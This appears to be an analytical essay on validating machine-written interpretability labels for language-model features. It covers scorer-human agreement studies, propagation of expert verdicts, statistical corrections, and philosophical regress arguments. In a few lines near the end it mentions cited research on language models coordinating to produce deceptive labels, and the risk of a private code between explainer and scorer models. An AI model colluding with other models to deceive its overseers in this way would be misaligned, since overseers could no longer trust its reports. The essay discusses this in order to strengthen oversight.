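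The follow-up studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters. Cammarata reports similar results for models as large as Kimi K3, which has trillions, but a margin of error calculated from a sample of one model's neurons doesn't apply to another model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the techniques apply to those labs' unpublished architectures, though some of the work probably transfers.

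The choice of what to count mattered in the follow-up too. Tigges and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needs few of its neurons at any moment, because switching off the weakest 92.2% raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. That test covered the model's "experts", blocks of neurons that it uses selectively, and left alone a shared block that is always on. According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), including the shared block raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%.

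inneratom-ai then applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number, rising from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. If 2% to 4% of those were not understood, a full account of one token would still have 6,000 to 11,000 gaps.

Other researchers doubt that the essay changes much. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. The summary also quotes an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's figure doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's 90%, since a person may know what most neurons respond to and still understand little about how the network combines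 them.

A labelling study announced by inneratom-ai may soon test the 90% figure directly. If 90% is right, a random sample of only 400 poles would give a margin of error of about 3 points, provided the raters agree beforehand on what counts as one job and how weak an activation can be before they ignore it.

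## Can a few human judgements be extended to the rest by machine?

A random sample shows roughly how many labels are bad, but not which of the unread labels are bad. Researchers have tried two ways to judge the unread labels using a small amount of human work. One is to check an automatic scorer against human judgements on a few features, then trust it on all of them. The other is to train a classifier on human judgements and use it to predict judgements for the remaining features.

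### Comparing scores with people's preferences

In their 2023 work, Bills and colleagues had contractors write and evaluate explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht report that people preferred the explanations with higher scores, which counts against the worry that high scores go to labels only a machine can use. Larger models scored explanations better but did not reach human performance, and GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did.

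If people prefer the higher-scoring of two labels, that supports using the score as a rough ranking. It doesn't show that a high-scoring label is accurate, because the better of two labels can still be poor. When Huang and colleagues audited labels from this project that had scored at least 0.8, the average precision was only 0.64.

### A scorer tuned to replace human judgement

By October 2024, machines seemed to have overtaken people at labelling neurons. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) labelled all 458,752 neurons of the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the research group Transluce. Their explainer wrote 25 candidate labels for a neuron's positive activations and 25 for its negative ones, and their scorer picked the best label from each set. The project cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

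They describe the scorer as "a proxy for human judgment", but they used no human ratings to train it. They fine-tuned a small language model to read a label and a passage and predict the neuron's real activation at each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. The scorer therefore learned to predict a neuron's behaviour from its label, rather than how people would interpret that label.

Four experts each described several neurons for comparison with the machine's labels. The expert whose descriptions scored best, who was also one of the researchers, then described 100 randomly chosen neurons. The expert saw the same kind of examples as the explainer, could try out drafts on the scorer, and spent an average of 3.6 minutes on each neuron. On new text, the machine's labels averaged 0.61 and the expert's 0.55. The machine's label scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons.

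The researchers didn't ask people which labels were better. They used scores to choose the expert and to make the final comparison, and the expert used the same scores to revise drafts. The machine also had 25 attempts at each label, while the expert made three on average. The best of many attempts tends to score higher even if the typical attempt is no better.

The scorer may also have been biased because it was trained on labels from a similar explainer. Choi and colleagues checked for this with a larger Llama model that they had not fine-tuned. The machine's labels still scored higher, 0.38 to 0.34, and won on 65 of the 100 neurons. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't explain the whole lead, but the explainer still had more attempts, and the second judge was also a language model.

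It is also unclear whether a reader would notice a lead of 0.06. For a neuron that responds to terms from reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), the machine's label scored 0.83 and the expert's 0.74. Both labels name reinforcement learning and list a few typical words, so most readers would learn the same thing from either.

The main risk, which Choi and colleagues acknowledge, is that fine-tuning may teach the scorer links between labels and activations that people can't interpret. Labels that are less clear to people could then score higher. They suggest training a future scorer on the activations that people would predict from a label. They also scored labels mostly on top-activating text, with 20 such passages for every five random ones, so labels that are too broad could score well. While trying out the labels, they found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated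 to the Bible.

### A 97.3% match and a correlation of 0.74

*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) tested its scorer against people more directly. The paper proposed a new way to train SAEs and used GPT-5-mini to score the labels. Three people with high-school-level English repeated the scorer's work on 30 features. Each wrote their own explanation of a feature and then predicted which of 15 new passages would activate it.

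The human predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time. But feature scores calculated from the human predictions had an average correlation of only 0.74 with those calculated from GPT-5-mini's. The correlations for the three people were 0.63, 0.74 and 0.86.

The two figures are compatible. A 97.3% match means about 12 disagreements in each person's 450 predictions. A feature's score is the share of its 15 passages that the judge predicts correctly, so one disagreement changes it by about 0.07. For most of the SAE designs in the study, scores averaged about 0.92, or little more than one mistake per feature. When scores are this close together, a dozen disagreements can easily change which features score highest.

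Easy passages also raise the match rate. In the study's printed example, the label is about round shapes, and the 15 passages include one about a cancelled transaction and another about Facebook. Nobody would expect the feature to activate on those, so each one adds an agreement.

The match rate is reassuring for comparing the average scores of SAE designs, as Jin and colleagues needed to do, but the correlation matters more for finding the bad labels in a set. The correlation was 0.74, so GPT-5-mini's scores account for 55% (0.74²) of the variation in the human scores. With only 30 features, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.52 to 0.87. The people also worked from their own explanations and never read the machine's, so the results show that people and GPT-5-mini make similar predictions from the same examples, but not whether people would accept the machine's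 labels.

Jin and colleagues also repeated the scoring with GPT-5, a larger model from the same developer. Its scores correlated with GPT-5-mini's at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the SAE design. This is somewhat closer than the agreement with people, as expected if the two models interpret text in somewhat similar ways.

### When the model keeps twice as many as the experts

The clearest comparison of a model with experts concerns the effects of changing features, not written labels. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) looked for SAE features that control personality traits, such as extraversion, in a model's answers. They turned each candidate feature up and down, collected the model's answers to open questions, and counted the feature as valid if the answers shifted steadily towards one end of the trait.

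A large language model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, and three psychologists judged the same 723 candidates separately. The psychologists first gave independent verdicts, with an average Fleiss's kappa of 0.74, and then settled their disagreements by discussion. The model kept 286 candidates, the psychologists accepted 138, and 103 were on both lists. The other cells follow from those numbers:

| | Psychologists accepted | Psychologists rejected | Total |
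|---|---|---|---|
| **Model kept** | 103 | 183 | 286 |
| **Model rejected** | 35 | 402 | 437 |
| **Total** | 138 | 585 | 723 |

Zhang and colleagues report the overlap as 74.64%, because the model kept 103 of the 138 that the experts accepted. In the terms used for labels, this is the model's recall. Someone who relies on the model's list needs to know its precision, which is only 36%, because the experts accepted 103 of the 286 that the model kept.

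The model and the psychologists agreed on 505 of the 723 candidates, or 70%. The psychologists rejected 81% of the candidates, so a rule that rejected every candidate would have agreed with them more often than the model did. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, is about 0.31.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model is a useful assistant but that precision still requires human oversight. In their final procedure, a psychologist audits the model's verdicts and sends uncertain cases to a panel of three. A psychologist who read only the features the model had kept would have 60% less to read but would miss a quarter of the valid features. That may suit someone who wants a few features that work, but it would not suit someone who needs to find every feature of a certain kind.

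### Near-chance scores in another setting

A scorer that agrees well with people on one set of features may still be uninformative on another. In a small experiment published on a forum in 2026, three methods each labelled 40 random features from a late layer of Gemma 3 27B, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the 120 labels by detection and fuzzing. All three methods averaged close to chance on both tests. A third test used a separate model to compare the meaning of labels and passages, and about 40% of the labels were closer to passages that did not activate the feature than to those that did.

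The experimenter concluded that either the labels or the tests must be somewhat broken, but the scores alone don't show which. The labels may well be at fault. Two of the methods based their labels on each feature's top five examples, and the tests used the next ten. One label named Redbubble, a website that prints designs on products. The top three examples mentioned it, but the eighth was an article about an Indian bandit. In that case, the low score correctly indicated a problem with the label, and perhaps with the feature too.

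*C²R* used much the same kind of tests, but on different features, labels and passages, and its scores averaged about 0.92. The scorer's 97.3% match with human judgements comes from one layer of a much smaller model, where most labels did well. The scorer was therefore little tested on the harder task of telling good labels from bad ones when many are bad.

### Training a classifier on experts' verdicts

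Kim and colleagues took the other route in DECODE, a visual tool published in November 2026. They tried it on the 16,384 features of one SAE, trained on a late layer of Gemma-2-9B. Three language models had each explained every feature, and every explanation had three automatic scores.

An expert using DECODE works through three stages. In the first, the expert looks at pairs of features with similar directions and decides whether each pair divides a single concept arbitrarily, as the "sta" and "state" features did. In the second, the expert decides whether a feature's explanations fit its examples. In the third, the expert decides what went wrong where the explanations don't fit.

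At each stage, a classifier learns from the expert's verdicts and then labels the features or pairs the expert did not see. The tool uses active selection to recommend cases for the expert to judge, choosing those likely to improve the classifier most. It begins with typical examples, 20 in the first two stages and 30 in the third. It then lists the cases closest to the classifier's boundary between categories. Finally, it trains two classifiers of other types and shows the expert cases where they contradict the first classifier's confident verdicts.

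Three interpretability researchers with one to three years' experience tested the tool. After a 30-minute tutorial, they made 138, 167 and 168 judgements in 127, 112 and 132 minutes respectively. Many of these were intermediate verdicts. The researchers placed only 88, 85 and 106 features in a final category by hand, about 0.5% to 0.6% of the total, and the classifiers categorised the rest.

| Category | Meaning | Features by hand (each expert) | Features after propagation |
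|---|---|---|---|
| Well-Explained | The explanations capture the pattern in the examples | 41, 40, 61 | 8,403; 7,567; 7,319 |
| Noisy Activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | 16, 20, 25 | 7,123; 7,369; 7,613 |
| Missed Syntax | The explanations omit a surface pattern, such as a shared word ending | 3, 6, 4 | 70; 1,187; 820 |
| Missed Context | The explanations omit a topic, domain or tone | 2, 3, 2 | 731; 243; 590 |
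| Incoherent Splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 26, 16, 14 | 57; 18; 42 |

In the rare categories, the results can depend heavily on a few verdicts. The first expert marked two features as Missed Context, and the classifier extended this to 731 features. The first expert marked three features as Missed Syntax and the second marked six, but after propagation the second expert's total was 17 times the first's.

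The common categories look far more stable. In all three sessions, 45% to 51% of features ended up in Well-Explained, and Noisy Activation was the main failure. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that the SAE causes more of the trouble than the explainers do. Some of this agreement may come from the tool. In the second stage, it automatically fails every feature with an average score below a threshold, and Kim and colleagues set the default threshold partly to make the two groups roughly equal. The experts all started from this default, though they could change it.

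### How accurate the propagated labels were

To measure quality, Kim and colleagues built a reference set from the 233 features that at least one expert had placed in a final category. One of the researchers decided the correct category for each, with help from a language model and without seeing the experts' categorizations.

They measured agreement with this reference by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the five categories with equal weight so that good results in the common categories don't hide failures in the rare ones. Missed Syntax and Missed Context account for only 27 of the 233 features, so a classifier that never used either category could still label about 88% of the features correctly. Its macro-F1 would be below 0.60, however, because two of its five F1 scores would be zero.

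| Source of the labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores alone | 0.36 |
| One expert, propagated labels only | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| One expert, manual labels only | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| One expert, both kinds together | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Two experts combined | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |

Guessing without any information about the features would give a macro-F1 of about 0.20 at most, so the propagated labels were only slightly better than guesses on this set. They also lowered each expert's overall result almost to the level of the automatic scores, which took no expert time.

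The 0.62 for three experts reflects only human labels and isn't evidence that propagation improves with more people. Every feature in the reference set had a manual label from at least one expert, so combining all three experts' labels replaced every propagated label in the set with a human one. This produced a net gain of 158 correct labels over the three sessions. Majority voting on the 33 features that more than one expert had judged added only nine. The 16,151 SAE features outside the reference set still had no human label.

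These results probably understate how well propagation worked across the whole SAE. Each expert's classifier was tested on features that the tool had chosen for the other two experts to judge, many of them through active selection, which favours ambiguous features. Ordinary features may be easier, but nobody measured this on a random sample.

Another likely reason for the poor results is that the classifier in the second and third stages receives only 11 numbers per feature, without the examples or the explanations. These numbers summarise the automatic scores, the agreement among the three explainers, and the activations. Two features with similar numbers will usually get the same category, even if a person who read the text would immediately put them in different categories.

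The experts made little use of the scores. One disregarded them, another said they had little influence, and the third consulted them but never changed a verdict because of them. So the classifier had to rely mostly on scores to reproduce decisions the experts had made by reading text.

The experts also disagreed about category boundaries, mainly how strictly to separate Well-Explained from Noisy Activation. Their kappas of 0.481 to 0.663 measure agreement only roughly, because the pairs of experts had just 16, 18 and 25 manually labelled features in common. Once a classifier copies a difference in strictness, that difference affects thousands of features. Kim and colleagues recommend that experts agree on a codebook, with model cases for each category, before propagation begins.

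### What the experts caught and what misled one of them

Expert judgement was much better than scores alone for spotting features with no coherent pattern. Labelling by scores alone identified only 10% of the Noisy Activation features in the reference set and mislabelled another 58% as Well-Explained. Labelling with an expert involved identified 67% to 87%. This matters for anyone who plans to use only the features marked as good, since noisy features with convincing explanations are the most likely to mislead.

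Despite this improvement, involving an expert meant finding only 55% to 75% of the Well-Explained features and 23% to 44% of the Incoherent Splitting ones, compared with 84% and 77% using the scores alone. Relying on the scores alone meant accepting too much, while the experts and their classifiers rejected too much. For safety work, wrongly rejecting a good label is usually the less serious mistake, because someone can look at the feature again.

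DECODE groups similar phrases from the three explainers into a summary, which had mixed effects. One expert could not find a pattern in a feature's examples until the summary suggested "careful examination of records". The expert went back to the examples, found several that didn't match, and rejected the explanation. The summary helped here by giving the expert an idea to test.

The summaries misled the expert who read them before the examples, and in the third stage this expert reversed three of the 36 second-stage verdicts (about 8%). By then, the second-stage classifier had presumably learned from the mistaken verdicts and applied them to other features. An expert who checks one label at a time can undo such a mistake completely, but after propagation someone would also have to retrain the classifier and reassign the features it had labelled.

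### Correcting the average instead of every label

Propagation and automatic judging are both meant to give a verdict on every label. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, uses a small human sample to correct only the average of a machine's verdicts. Survey statisticians have long used similar corrections.

Suppose a judge gives a verdict f on each of N labels, with 1 for bad and 0 for good. People then give their own verdict y on a random sample of n labels. The estimated share of bad labels is

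(1/N) Σ f_i + (1/n) Σ (y_j − f_j)

The first term is the judge's average over all N labels. The second is the average difference between people and the judge in the sample, and it removes the judge's bias whatever its cause.

Suppose a machine judge rejects 12% of a million labels. In a random sample of 400, people reject 80 and the judge rejects 48, with 40 rejected by both. The human rejection rate in the sample is 8 percentage points higher than the judge's (80/400 − 48/400). Adding this difference to the judge's 12% gives a corrected estimate that people would reject 20% of all the labels.

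People alone would also have estimated 20% from this sample, since 80 of the 400 labels were bad. Adding the judge reduces the margin of error from 3.9 points to 3.3, which people alone could have achieved by checking about 560 labels. If the judge had disagreed with people on only 16 of the 400 labels, 14 of them bad labels that it approved, the margin would have been 1.9 points, equivalent to people checking about 1,640 labels.

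Adding a poor model judge's verdicts can make the estimate less precise. Suppose the 723 candidates of Zhang and colleagues were a random sample from a far larger set that the model had also judged. The psychologists' verdicts alone would estimate the share of valid features with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Adding the model's verdicts with the formula above would raise that margin to 3.7 points, because the model and the psychologists disagreed so often.

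A refined version avoids this by giving the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. With the best weight, and a judge that has covered far more labels than people have, the margin of error is √(1 − r²) times the margin from human judgements alone, where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. For the 723 candidates, r is about 0.35 and the margin shrinks by only 6%. If r were 0.74, the correlation between human scores and GPT-5-mini's in *C²R*, the margin would shrink by a third, and each human judgement would count for about 2.2 made without the judge. That correlation is too low to trust the judge on single labels, but it would still save more than half of the human work needed to estimate an average.

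The correction is a single number for the whole set, so it doesn't repair individual verdicts. In the first example, the million labels include about 100,000 bad ones that the judge approved and 20,000 good ones that it rejected. The correction raises the estimated number of bad labels from 120,000 to 200,000, but it doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong. A label that the judge approved still has about an 11% chance of being bad, and adding 8 points to every verdict would leave the labels in the same order.

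The method also treats people's verdicts as correct. If the human judges overlook labels that are too broad, or make as many mistakes as the crowd workers in *Beyond Top Activations*, the corrected average will contain those errors too.

It also needs a sample in which every label had a known chance of selection, which rules out the features that DECODE picked for its experts. One of the experts suggested that, after propagation, the tool could show a random sample of the features that the classifier had labelled with confidence. Judging 200 of those would take about three hours at the experts' pace and would show how often the confident labels were wrong, which the reference set can't do.

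The same correction works within a group, such as all labels with low scores or all labels that mention deception, as long as people judge a random sample from that group. Smaller groups allow more specific conclusions, but each needs its own sample, and a conclusion about a single label requires a person to judge that label.

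## Is human judgement a sound place for the regress to stop?

DECODE's classifiers learn to copy experts' verdicts, and prediction-powered inference moves a machine's average towards the human one. Both treat the human verdict as the right answer. The usual argument for trusting machine-written labels makes the same assumption:

- A label deserves trust because a scorer rated it highly.
- The scorer deserves trust because its verdicts match people's.
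- People's verdicts need no further check.

A high score is weak evidence by itself, as the audit by Huang and colleagues showed. It helps if the scorer agrees with people, but a scorer that copies people also copies their mistakes. Suppose people are right about 80% of labels, and the scorer gives the same yes-or-no verdict on 95%. The scorer is then right about between 75% and 85%, depending on whether it is wrong or right where it disagrees with people. Even a perfect match would leave it at 80%. The argument is therefore only as strong as its claim about people, and philosophers have argued about such claims since antiquity.

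### The regress problem and its three answers

Klein's *Infinitism* describes the problem as a conversation in which someone gives a reason for a belief and a questioner asks for a reason for that reason. The questioning can go on forever, return to a reason already given, or stop at a claim with no reason behind it, and none of these looks satisfactory. For labels, the equivalents are an endless series of models checking models, two models that check each other, and a person whose judgement everyone accepts.

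Aristotle, whom Klein quotes, criticised people who want a reason for everything, including a reason to trust whoever judges which people are healthy. He thought reasoning has to start from something that nobody has proved. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus argued instead that we should suspend judgement when a proof begins from a bare assumption.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* traces much of the difficulty to a principle with two requirements. Anyone who believes one thing on the basis of another needs good reason to believe the evidence and good reason to think it makes the conclusion probable. A short "lifeline" on someone's palm is easy to see, but it is no reason to expect an early death unless there is reason to think palm lines predict lifespan.

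Labels have the same weak point, because high scores may not go with accurate labels. Software calculates the scores from recorded activations, and nobody doubts the scores themselves. The same doubt about accuracy applies to the verdicts of every new checker. Some philosophers deny that we need a reason to trust the connection between scores and accuracy. For them, a reliable scorer could be enough, even if nobody had shown that it was reliable.

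Foundationalism is the view that some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs, and that all other justified beliefs rest on these. Howard-Snyder and Coffman, in *Three Arguments Against Foundationalism*, call such beliefs basic. "I have a headache" is a typical example. A foundationalist about labels would look for human judgements that are just as direct.

Coherentists hold that beliefs support each other as a set rather than in a chain, so no belief has to come last. They would trust a label because the score, the rater's judgement and the results of other tests fit together. *The Structure of Justification* argues that coherentism has trouble securing a connection to truth. The same problem could arise with labels, since three explainers that learned from much the same text could agree on a wrong one. Kim and colleagues use agreement among three explainers as a sign of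 reliability, but warn that it may reflect shared biases.

Infinitism, which Klein defends, accepts that any reason can be questioned further. It doesn't require anyone to work through an infinite series of reasons, only to be able to give a further reason when asked. No research team can pay for endless checks, but infinitism still describes a sensible attitude to the checks a team does make, which is to accept a human verdict until somebody raises a specific doubt. Turri, in *On the Regress Argument for Infinitism*, replies that a foundationalist can answer such doubts equally well.

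### What "stop" could mean

People who say that the regress stops with human judgement may mean one of three things. The first is that the judgement needs no support, just as a belief about one's own headache needs none. The second is that people are in fact reliable judges of labels, whether or not anyone has shown it. Klein calls this kind of theory austere reliabilism, on which a belief is justified simply because the right sort of process caused it. The third and most modest is that human judgement is good enough for a stated purpose, such as choosing which features to study next.

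The claims that human judgement is reliable, good enough, or better than the alternatives need different evidence. Error rates show how reliable it is. Deciding whether it is good enough also requires knowing how much harm a mistake would do. Bricken and colleagues wrote that they had no metric they trusted more than human judgement. That is only a comparison, so it could be true even if human judgement were a poor metric.

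A verdict on a label always needs support. A rater who reads "The road runs 40 km north" and judges that it contains a unit of measurement is making about as direct a judgement as anyone can make about text. But if the same rater approves "units of measurement" as the label for a feature, they are inferring from perhaps twenty examples to every other input the feature will ever receive, and they need a reason to think the twenty are representative. In the marking task that Oikarinen and colleagues designed, people make only the direct kind of judgement, and software does the comparison with activations.

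Direct judgements can also be wrong, as the crowd workers' mistakes on photographs show, but that doesn't disqualify them as foundations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most foundationalists now accept fallible foundations. Infallible beliefs, which Descartes required, are too few to support much knowledge. Some modern versions of foundationalism treat how things seem to a person as a reason for belief unless there is evidence against it. On this view, a rater's judgement that a passage mentions coffee stands until something counts against it, such as a second rater's disagreement or the discovery that the rater spent one second on the passage.

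When raters see only examples that activate a feature, their approval of a label is no evidence that the label is narrow enough, so their verdicts on whole labels can't be presumed sound.

### What people add to the check

Klein asks of any proposed foundation E, "In virtue of what is E a proper ending point?" To show why this matters, Klein imagines a philosopher who holds that beliefs formed on a Wednesday need no support. The theory is absurd because the day of the week has nothing to do with truth. "A human said so" would be just as poor an answer, unless coming from a human makes a verdict on a label more likely to be right.

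Explainer and scorer models read the text themselves, as people do, and can read far more of it. Human judgement is therefore not a sounder place for the regress to stop just because people read the text instead of relying on a score.

A better reason to stop at human judgement is that labels are written for people. A human reader is therefore an obvious safeguard against a private code between explainer and scorer. A third model might share the code, and Kim and colleagues cite research in which language models coordinated to produce deceptive labels. Competent readers have some authority over what a label such as "ironic apologies" means, but none over when a feature is active.

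People may also make different mistakes from automatic scorers. In DECODE, the automatic scores accepted too much, while the experts and their classifiers rejected too much, which makes the two more useful together than if they erred in the same direction. Kim and colleagues' results support the claim that experts added information to scores from one scorer, Llama 3.1 70B. This is narrower than their conclusion that human oversight is essential for breaking the self-referential loop, because a different model might have added some of that information too.

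Another argument for resting diagnosis on human judgement is that people are accountable. A person can explain a verdict and answer for its consequences, which is a good reason to have a person sign off on an important decision, but this accountability doesn't make the verdict more accurate.

### What raters depend on

DECODE's software chooses the passages and summarises the explanations. It also shades each token by how strongly the feature responded and outlines recurring phrases in blue. When the expert compares two features, the software shows each feature's best-scoring explanation above its examples, as what Kim and colleagues call "an initial interpretive anchor".

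All of this helps someone who has about a minute per feature. But the Llama explainer had received 20 activating examples per feature, drawn in the same way, so both the explainer and the expert were likely to miss anything that this kind of sample leaves out. One expert asked for a way to type in new text and see whether the feature responded, which would have let the expert choose at least some of the evidence.

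Raters also bring their own concepts. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars attacked the idea that experience gives people knowledge before they apply any concepts to it. Laurence BonJour turned this attack into a dilemma for foundationalists. If an experience involves no concepts, it can't support one belief over another. If it does involve concepts, the person has already classified something, and that classification could be wrong and needs its own support.

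Without concepts, a rater would see only shaded marks on a screen, which fit no label better than another. A rater who sees the marks as mentions of coffee has already chosen one classification, and the right one might have been "words containing *coff*". People seem to prefer some kinds of concept to others. One of DECODE's experts found surface patterns easier to overlook than meanings, and the raters who described units of Pythia-70M tended to name a topic and miss the grammar.

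How much this matters depends on how closely a model's features match human concepts. Ronge and colleagues cite a review that finds no principled reason why they should, and note that this conflicts with the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that people, language models and other cognitive systems converge on similar concepts. If the hypothesis is right, a rater's ordinary vocabulary is well suited to describing features. If it is wrong, some features have no accurate short label, and a rater will tend to approve the nearest familiar one. Reading twenty passages cannot test the hypothesis, so in both cases the rater's verdict relies on an untested assumption about the model.

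Some foundationalists reply to Sellars that a person can be aware of a fact, a thought and the match between them all at once, and that no further justification is needed. The reply works quite well for a rater judging whether a passage is about coffee, who can be aware of both the passage and the idea of coffee. It doesn't support the verdict that a feature tracks coffee, because the rater hasn't seen most of the inputs that would make that verdict true or false.

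### Calibration without known answers

The usual way to test an instrument is to try it on cases with known answers. The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that scientists at the edge of a field may have no such cases. *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (Franklin, 1999) summarises Collins as holding that a correct outcome is one from a good apparatus, and a good apparatus is one that gives the correct outcome. For raters, the circle would be that a correct label is one a good rater accepts, and a good rater is one who accepts correct labels.

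According to Perovic's *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (2017), Collins thought that calibration alone could not end the regress, and that agreement from outside the experiment ended it. Franklin answered that calibration is a reasonable way to validate an instrument's results independently of how anyone interprets them.

Researchers can calibrate raters much as Franklin describes, by planting labels they know to be wrong. Collins's worry then returns in a smaller form, because the planted errors may not resemble natural ones. Calibration on ImageNet has the same limit, since an error rate for recognising lizards in photographs may be a poor guide to how well raters recognise irony in a paragraph.

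Before anyone can check a label, someone has to decide what it means. One of Huang and colleagues' examples is "years between 2000 and 2003", which may or may not include 2000 and 2003. Suppose the feature is active on all four years and nothing else. The same label then has a recall of 1 if the rater includes both end years and 0.5 if the rater leaves them out. Huang and colleagues adopted the inclusive reading and remarked that "the explanations often need their own explanations".

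People's ordinary understanding is a natural place to end another apparent regress, in which a label needs an explanation, that explanation needs another, and so on. Foundationalists say that definitions must end in concepts people grasp without further definition, and nobody needs a definition of "Thursday". But readers who agree about every clear case of a label may still disagree about borderline ones. Researchers can resolve much of this disagreement by writing down the intended reading before the test and publishing it with the label, so that later readers know which reading the rater approved.

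### Two human standards with a model inside

Even when a study presents human judgement as the standard, people often don't judge alone. To build DECODE's reference set, for example, one of the researchers and Claude Opus 4.8 first labelled the features separately, using the evidence that the interface displays. The researcher then consulted the model's written rationale for each of its labels before settling the final labels.

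The researcher worked carefully, spending about eight hours in total, or roughly two minutes per feature, compared with about half a minute to a minute for each expert judgement. But the model's rationales also shaped the final labels. Where the researcher changed a label because of a rationale, an expert who had made the researcher's original choice would lose credit for it. Kim and colleagues say that the set reflects one author's interpretation of the categories "rather than independent ground truth". Scoring the experts again using the researcher's first labels, made before the rationales came in, would show how much the model's influence affected their scores.

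The experts' own judgements have no firmer backing. Kim and colleagues accept that nobody can validate a single expert externally, and they propose agreement among experts as a substitute. Their study was meant to ground machine judgements in human ones, but its experts need other experts to validate them, and its reference set depended on a model. The resulting structure looks more coherentist than foundationalist.

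The crowd studies of image networks also mix human and machine judgement, because their cheapest estimate starts from a prior supplied by SigLIP, the image-matching model. In the 2025 preprint, Oikarinen and colleagues also used SigLIP to score labelling methods without people. They found that the methods' ranking was stable across the two evaluations, and took this as a sign that SigLIP-based scoring is reliable. But if the human result includes SigLIP's prior, some of that agreement comes from using SigLIP in both evaluations.

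The version with a uniform prior is a fairer test. For the network ViT-B-16, it ranked the five methods in the same order as SigLIP. For ResNet-50, it moved Describe-and-Dissect from fourth place to second, while the version with SigLIP's prior moved it only to third. The gaps between the middle methods were within the margin of error, so the change of order proves little. People's judgements supported SigLIP's ranking to a fair extent. The uniform-prior results are the better evidence for this, although SigLIP helped choose the images there too.

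### How thermometers earned trust without a standard

Even if people can't serve as an unquestioned standard, they might still be useful as one fallible instrument among several. The philosopher Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how scientists managed with only fallible instruments. Some of Chang's figures, reproduced in lecture notes from NYU, compare thermometers filled with different liquids. They all read 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at its boiling point, but when the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one read 26.

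An experimenter could not have found out which liquid expanded evenly with temperature without already knowing the temperature. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. It arises whenever people infer a quantity they can't observe from one they can, because testing the law that connects the two requires values for both. The same problem arises when people infer a label's accuracy from a rater's approval of it.

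Defining a good label as one that people accept would end the regress. The physicist Ernst Mach took a similar view of measurement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*. He thought there was no fact about which liquid expands most evenly until people choose one as the standard. But if acceptance made a label good, people's approval could never be mistaken, and they could no longer learn from it when the feature is active, which is why they wanted the label.

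In the 1840s the French chemist and physicist Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without a standard to compare them against. He built several of the same type, varied details that should not affect the reading, and checked whether they still agreed. Air thermometers did better than other types. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* calls this kind of agreement "comparability" and treats it as a minimal condition for a measurable quantity, since one situation can't have several incompatible temperatures just because the instruments differ.

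Researchers can apply Regnault's test to raters too, by keeping the feature and the label fixed and varying things that should make no difference, such as the draw of examples, the source of the text, and whether the rater reads the explainer's summary first. Human interpretation has already failed versions of this test. Neurons in BERT seemed to mean different things in different text collections, and one of DECODE's experts reversed three verdicts after reading summaries before examples. Agreement between two raters who look at the same twenty passages is not a result of this test, because nothing relevant varied.

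Passing Regnault's comparisons would not have shown that a thermometer was right. He did not establish that air expands evenly, and the comparisons reached only about 340°C, according to lecture notes from NYU. Somebody could always vary another detail. According to Mapping Ignorance, Chang holds that scientists had to use trained judgement to decide when the readings agreed well enough to support further work. Human judgement is therefore needed again, to decide whether the instruments are good enough for a purpose.

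Chang calls the longer process epistemic iteration. In The HPS Podcast's summary, inquiry starts from an imperfect position and uses its own results to correct it. With temperature, the starting point was the human sense of hot and cold. People came to trust early instruments because the readings roughly agreed with that sense, and then used the instruments to overrule it. For example, lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, but the thermometer reading is the same in both cases.

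Research on labels has gone through one round of this. At first, people rated labels against the examples that activated a feature most strongly, and the first methods gained credibility from their approval. Comparison with activations on other inputs then showed that raters were approving labels that were too broad, and some researchers began asking people to mark concepts instead of approving labels. Label checkers have an advantage over Regnault because they can record exactly when a feature is active, though they still have to estimate which inputs fit the label.

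Iteration is less useful to an engineer who has to decide this month whether a label is safe to use in a monitor. According to Chang, quoted in another set of NYU notes, coherentism shows its potential only as "a philosophy of progress, rather than justification". The engineer needs justification for the label now, and the prospect that checks will improve does not provide it.

### What independence requires

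Agreement between fallible instruments is stronger evidence if they work differently. In the late eighteenth century, the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. According to the NYU notes, Chang holds that the methods Wedgwood's critics preferred had no firmer basis than the clay, and that the best reason to trust them was that they gave similar results. One method used the time an object took to cool and another used the expansion of air, so the same error was unlikely to affect both.

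The philosopher Ian Hacking made a similar argument about microscopes. If two quite different physical systems show the same pattern of dots, it would be a preposterous coincidence for the pattern to be an artefact of both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* explains that different apparatuses have different systematic errors, and that scientists need other strategies, such as calibration, when only one type is available.

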